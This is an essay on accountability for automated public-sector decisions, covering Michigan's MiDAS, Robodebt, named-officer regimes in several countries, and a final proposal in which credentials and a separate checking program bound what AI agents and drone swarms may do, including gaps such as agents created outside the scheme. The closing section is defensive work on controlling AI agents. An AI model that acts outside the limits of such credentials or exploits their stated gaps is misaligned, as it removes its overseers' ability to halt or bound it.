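Michigan's unemployment agency began using a program called MiDAS in October 2013. For almost two years the program applied fixed rules to find fraud, often without human review. One rule spread a worker's earnings evenly over the weeks of a quarter, much as Robodebt spread them over a year. People accused of fraud faced penalties of up to four times the disputed benefit. When the agency later reviewed about 22,000 fully automated findings, it reversed some 93% of them.

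Some of those people sued agency officials personally. American officials normally have qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In January 2019 a federal appeal court refused to grant it on the main claim, holding that the right to proper notice and a hearing before losing benefits was already clearly established. It did grant immunity on claims about unequal treatment and unlawful seizure. At that early stage, the court was deciding whether the case could continue and had to assume the allegations were true. No judgment against the officials followed.

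The money came from a separate lawsuit against the agency. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held, 4 to 3, that people could claim damages from the state for violations of its constitution. That October the state agreed to pay US$20 million. The 2019 ruling shows that officials can't count on immunity just because a program made the decisions.

### Why findings seldom led to penalties

Individual guilt was difficult to prove in the Robodebt case because knowledge was divided among different people. Social Services lawyers understood the law, Withnell knew that the plan depended on averaging, and ministers read a submission that mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. Together, they knew enough to recognise that the scheme was unlawful. But criminal guilt depends on what one person knew and intended, so criminal law is poorly suited to cases where many people share responsibility,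 known as the problem of many hands.

The legal tests also leave out much serious misconduct. Kilgour agreed with many of Holmes's criticisms but wrote that serious maladministration is often not corruption. She found that Wilson had failed in 2015 to make sure that her staff thought the scheme lawful, but the finding of corruption concerned what Wilson told the Ombudsman two years later. Thompson would not accept negligent ignorance as an excuse for an official, but these tests often allow it. As a result, an official who never asks for legal advice may be less likely to face an adverse finding than one who asks and ignores the answer.

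Most of those responsible had left their posts by the time the findings were made. Withnell and Wilson had retired, and the government that introduced Robodebt had lost office before the Royal Commission began. Workplace discipline depends on acting quickly, but the inquiries that establish the facts take years. In the Horizon case, too, the police were still preparing files more than a decade after the prosecutions stopped.

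The state also pays most of the financial costs. It funded both Robodebt settlements, and taxpayers covered A$2.55 million in legal costs for the former ministers who gave evidence to the Royal Commission. The state should compensate victims, because no official could afford A$475 million and the treasury had received the money taken from them. But a settlement costs the responsible officials nothing, and it can end the only case in which a judge might have examined their conduct. Felicity de Somerville, who had A$11,500 taken from her bank account by the government in 2017, told reporters that the lack of consequences was "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

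### The case for restraint

Some of the penalties that were never imposed would have been unjust. Holmes referred six people as possibly corrupt, and Kilgour cleared four of them after hearing further evidence. If officials had punished all six in 2023, at least some would have been penalised for conduct that Kilgour later did not find proven. In Musolino's case, Holmes had said that a conversation nobody had written down might raise a question of dishonesty, but Kilgour thought it impossible to know what anyone had said in it.

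Protecting witnesses also helps inquiries learn what happened. The anti-corruption commission can compel people to answer, but prosecutors can't use those answers against them. Without that protection, Wilson might well have kept to her earlier statement that she could not remember. The public learned more about Robodebt, but the criminal case was weaker as a result. Parliament accepted that trade-off when it wrote the law, and it seems defensible for a scheme that harmed hundreds of thousands of people.

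Hearing all the evidence in private is harder to justify. Kilgour feared that public hearings would prejudice possible trials and unfairly damage reputations. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* replies that several New South Wales politicians gave evidence in public to the state's anti-corruption body and still went to prison. It also points out that Kilgour's report names all 39 witnesses anyway. Kilgour could not have known at the start that there would be no trials, but the public must now judge her conclusions about who was believable without having seen anyone testify.

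Harsher punishment could also make officials hide their mistakes. Golightly's staff told Kilgour that they were afraid to bring her bad news. According to Kilgour, Wilson misled the Ombudsman because she feared censure for an earlier failure. An agency that wants to hear about faults early would do better to treat honest errors leniently and keep its harshest penalties for hiding them. If an official had admitted in January 2017 that Robodebt's averaging was probably unlawful, it could have spared people nearly three more years of false debts.

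## Does naming an accountable officer in advance help?

The Robodebt inquiries spent years working out who should have checked that the scheme was lawful, and by then most of those people had left their posts. A government can settle the question before a system goes into use by naming an accountable officer, an office-holder who must answer for the system or its decisions.

Before the first draw, the president of the tenant's court could have issued an order making the head of the registry accountable for the allocation program. The order would say what she answers for, including the accuracy of the absence list, and would let her suspend the draw if she doubted the list. She would report to the judicial council every three months, and the council could discipline her if she had skipped the checks. The tenant's lawyer would then know whom to ask about the two missing judges, and she could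 not reply that she thought somebody else was checking absences. Expecting that question would also give her a reason to compare the list with the duty roster herself, so ideally he would never need to ask it.

A deeming provision also connects an office-holder to a program's output, but its main use is to give people a decision to challenge, and it may not require the office-holder to do anything. Designation gives her work to do before anything goes wrong. Governments differ over how much work that is and what happens if she neglects it:

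| Regime | Officer | Main duty | Who checks | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, automated decisions | Assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme | Assess the system's impact and meet the matching requirements | Treasury Board Secretariat | General public-service measures |
| Australia, AI in government | Accountable officials, plus an owner for each use | Carry out the policy; assess and monitor each use | Digital Transformation Agency | No penalty specified |
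| Australia, Defence | Accountable officer for each AI capability | Answer for its actions, outcomes and decisions | Defence's AI centre, parliamentary committees, auditors | No penalty specified |
| United States, federal agencies | Chief AI officer, plus whoever accepts the risk | Oversee the safeguards and decide on waivers; sign for the risk | Office of Management and Budget | The agency must stop using the system |
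| Britain, finance | Senior managers | Take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area | Financial regulators | Fines and bans |

### Approval that rises with the stakes

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* assigns its duties to the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme that uses the system, unless the department's head names someone else. An assistant deputy minister is a senior civil servant. Before the system starts, the responsible official must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. The official must also review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes.

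The assessment places the system at one of four levels. According to the law firm Osler, the department may need peer review, human involvement in decisions, extra training, and approval from higher up, depending on the level. At the lower two levels, nobody above the assistant deputy minister has to approve the system. At level three, the department's top civil servant must approve it, and at level four, the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve it. These approval rules are useful because an official cannot accept the most serious risks alone, and her superiors cannot later say they had never heard of the system.

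The directive also covers simple programs. Its 2021 text, from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, applies to any system, tool or statistical model that recommends or makes an administrative decision about a client, whether or not it uses machine learning. But the secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists some large exclusions: the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces, and any system from before April 2020 that has not been significantly modified since. Only the scheduled review could have caught a fault like the one in Australia's unemployment benefits, where the program stayed the same after the law changed.

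For its fourth review of the directive, the secretariat proposed that the responsible official approve a summary of how the system meets the requirements and submit it before the system starts. *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* states the goal as to "increase and verify departmental compliance", which suggests that the secretariat had been relying heavily on departments' word. *Text changes to the Directive* proposes that a department's head be allowed to delegate the duties only to a "senior official" instead of any "person". A department could then no longer give them to a junior employee with no say over the programme. The secretariat planned to publish the revised directive in late spring 2025, according to its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*.

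### One officer, or several

Australia's first AI policy for government took effect in September 2024 and required every agency to name accountable officials. These officials had to answer for carrying out the policy, but the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountable officials* said the policy did not make them responsible for the agency's uses of AI. An agency could therefore name an accountable official and still have nobody designated to answer for its CV-scanning program.

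Since 15 December 2025, the second version of the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) has required agencies to designate someone accountable for each AI use within the policy's scope. Under the DTA's *Standard for accountability*, this "use case owner" must assess the system's impact, monitor it and reassess it when necessary. Agencies record the owner's name and email address in an internal register, which they send to the DTA every six months.

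The standard lets agencies choose one person, several people, or the chair of a committee as an accountable official. Agencies can also split a use case owner's accountability between business and technology staff, and the owner can delegate tasks. In its *AI transparency statement*, the Digital Transformation Agency named two accountable officials, its chief technology officer and its chief operating officer. Sharing accountability can work if one person answers for a model's accuracy and the other for whether to use it. Without a written division, each may assume that the other has checked, as the policy staff and lawyers did over the unlawful benefit cancellations.

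An agency must tell the Digital Transformation Agency about any new high-risk use, but the standard says this is not meant to stop the agency from going ahead. The register also covers only AI. Its options for the type of technology are generative AI, machine learning, natural language processing and computer vision, so a rules-based program like the one that sets aged care funding does not clearly fit any of them. The government may deal with such programs separately. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General is leading a government move to regulate automated decisions.

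Brookes reported in *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability* that the first policy left out Defence and the intelligence agencies. The Australian Department of Defence has since published its own rules, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), which require an identifiable official to be "specifically accountable for the actions, outcomes and decisions" of AI-enabled functions. Suppose a colonel's unit is to receive a program that proposes targets. The accountable officer might be the capability's manager while Defence is buying the program, and then the colonel. Before the program enters service, the manager must document and accept its risks and limitations and tell the colonel about them, and Defence must record the transfer of accountability. The colonel can delegate authority down the chain of command but stays accountable. She must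 also choose how people will control the program and make sure they have the training to do it.

The handover record is the most useful part of the Defence policy. Command responsibility was not designed to reach the officials who bought the program, but under the policy they remain accountable for their own decisions after they hand it over, and a document should show what they knew. The policy is weaker on outside review. It lists parliamentary committees, the Auditor-General and other outside bodies, but these mostly examine Defence as an organisation and would seldom look at one handover.

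### An officer who can waive the safeguards

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) requires each American federal agency to have a chief AI officer. This memorandum comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the agencies. It also sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, human oversight and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal.

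The person who answers for a particular system is usually someone else. An employee who did not help develop the system reviews its impact assessment, and an official then signs to accept the risk. Vought wants this official to be at the "lowest appropriate level" and preferably accountable for the programme's results. The head of a benefits office may well understand the risks better than a technology executive in Washington, but may also be too junior to refuse a system that superiors want.

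The chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a specific system if applying it would increase risks overall or seriously obstruct critical operations. She must give written reasons, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and certify every year that the waiver is still valid. She cannot delegate this power. These documents show who permitted what better than most of the records in the Robodebt or Horizon cases.

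But the same officer is also supposed to promote AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates", and granting too many waivers can serve that part of the job. Agencies also differ in how they treat waivers. The National Archives allows them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. The Department of Homeland Security's policy, revised in 2026, lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement of the department's AI directive, including its list of prohibited uses, as long as the exception complies with the law and government-wide policy (MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*). The officer can also order the department to retire a system that breaks the rules.

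An agency doesn't need a waiver if it decides that a system is not high-impact. Vought's memorandum presumes that AI for pre-employment screening is high-impact when it is a principal basis for the decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, said that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports. The two positions are compatible if a person makes the decision. But research on human reviewers gives little reason to assume that AI described as "support" only supports the decision, and a manager who interprets the word broadly can exempt a hiring tool from the requirements for high-impact AI. Those requirements don't cover programs that only follow rules written by people.

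### Fines for individual managers

Britain's financial regulators can punish the named officer personally under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission had found that senior bankers could avoid blame for failures because responsibility was collective and nobody had written down who was in charge of what.

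Regulators must approve a firm's senior managers before they take up their jobs. For each manager, the firm files a statement of responsibilities describing her area, and larger firms also keep a map showing how the areas fit together. When the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, a regulator can fine or ban her if she did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped the idea before the regime began, so the regulator must prove that they had not.

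The regime has no separate senior manager for AI. If a bank's lending model discriminates, the manager in charge of lending, operations or risk may have to answer, depending on the statements. It is less clear what counts as reasonable steps when nobody can read the model's rule. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers should have about AI. According to Blycha and colleagues, Australian financial regulators now ask firms to turn awareness of AI risks into tested controls. A manager with only a written AI policy would probably not satisfy them.

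### Does anyone behave differently?

The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the British regime, evaluated it in 2020. About 95% of the firms that answered its survey said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. Firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and the survey had no comparison group of firms without the regime. The figure still suggests that managers noticed the regime.

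Fines have been rare. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, then the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The small number of fines might mean that managers behave well, or that regulators find the cases hard to prove. The threat of an investigation may also be enough to deter misconduct, because a banker who needs regulators' approval for her next job has a lot to lose.

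The American rules have had a clearer test, because agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies told its reporters or published. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact systems and retired four others or moved them back to development. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. A few agencies seem to have missed the deadline altogether.

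That is an improvement on earlier American rules, whose implementation Stanford HAI's *Federal AI Leadership and Compliance* (2025) describes as weak and inconsistent. The deadline made some agencies withdraw systems, which few accountability rules have done. It's hard to credit the named officers for this, since the agencies faced losing the systems whoever held the post. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* found large differences in how many each one called high-impact. An agency that reports few high-impact systems may be cautious about what it buys, or it may leave the label off systems that should have it.

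None of this evidence measures whether fewer people received a wrong decision. To find out, a government could introduce accountable officers in some benefit offices a year before others and compare how many decisions each group of offices later had to reverse.

### A scapegoat appointed in advance

Critics of designation fear that it creates a moral crumple zone, in which a named person takes the blame for failures they couldn't prevent. Suppose a ministry makes a regional personnel manager the owner of a program that ranks job applicants. Head office chose the supplier and signed a three-year contract. The supplier won't disclose the program's error rates, the finance department refuses to pay for independent tests, and the applicant records come from another agency. If the program unfairly rejects older applicants, the register will name the manager as accountable, although the manager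 could do nothing about it. People at head office may also take less care because someone else is formally accountable.

The usual reply is that people should be given responsibility only for what they have the power to control. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a guide for teams whose AI agents write software, has a section headed "Assign responsibility only where control exists." It also distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the software runs anyway, from an effective gate, where a rejection stops the software. By this distinction, if the ministry can switch the program on without the personnel manager's signature, the signature is merely advisory.

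The power to halt the system is probably the most important one to give the accountable officer, because it helps her get the others. A supplier that has ignored her requests for test results is likely to hand them over once she can suspend its product. But the power is of little use if the consequences of using it are too severe. An official who could stop a fraud-detection program only by stopping benefits for 50,000 families will leave it running. She needs a fallback, such as staff who can process urgent claims by hand, and a superior who won't punish her for a false alarm.

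If agencies match responsibility to control too strictly, though, officials will have a reason to avoid control. The personnel manager would be safer if she never asked for the error rates. British regulators dealt with this problem in the case of Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer of the bank TSB. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which left many of them unable to use their accounts. The main supplier belonged to TSB's parent company, so Abarca could hardly run or replace it. The Prudential Regulation Authority still fined him £81,620 in 2023 for not making sure the bank got enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

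That standard seems fair to a manager with partial control, because he is judged on what he could have done with the powers he had. He could have asked for better evidence and advised the board to wait. He also did not carry all the blame, since regulators had already fined the bank £48.65 million, about 600 times his own fine.

An officer with almost no power can still report a problem to someone who has more. In a 2026 case about the casino company Star Entertainment, which Blycha and colleagues discuss, Australia's Federal Court held that two senior executives had breached their duty of care, partly by failing to inform the board of risks or escalate them properly. It dismissed the claims against the non-executive directors. The same principle could protect the personnel manager. If she writes to head office that she can't vouch for the program without the error rates, and head office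 tells her to carry on, head office should answer for the result. Canada's directive makes some of this escalation automatic by sending the riskiest systems to ministers. Neither Australian policy covers what happens when an accountable officer asks for money or data and her superiors refuse, and each would be fairer to the officer if it did.

### Credentials that carry the officer's name

A register shows who is accountable for a system, but it can't stop the system from exceeding its authority. Blycha and colleagues propose a way to identify the accountable person and enforce the limits of an AI agent's authority, with the Australian Defence policy as one example. Defence would register each system and attach a digital instrument that records the accountable officer and the limits of what she has authorised. Defence would have to amend the instrument to transfer accountability, so the register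 could not keep listing an officer who had left.

Suppose the officer authorises a group of surveillance drones to search a valley until Friday. The lead drone receives a credential with those limits and issues narrower ones to five others. Before a drone acts, a separate program compares the action with its instruments and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a named person. Even if the drones lose contact with their base, their authority ends at the edge of the valley or on Friday. The officer can also revoke a credential earlier, if the message gets through. The proposal gives her the power to halt the system, the power a designated officer most often lacks.

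Blycha and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. A drone or agent that someone creates outside the participating software holds no credential, so the limits don't bind it, although registered systems can refuse to deal with it. Badly drafted instruments could do more harm than good. The design has no formal specification yet, and the claims that it prevents certain failures depend on one. The proposal is also untested. Simulations at a supercomputing centre are comparing the harm agents cause with and without it, but Blycha and colleagues have not published any results.

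Even if the credentials work, the officer has to handle every decision the program refers to her. If a swarm refers 180 in an hour, she has 20 seconds for each.
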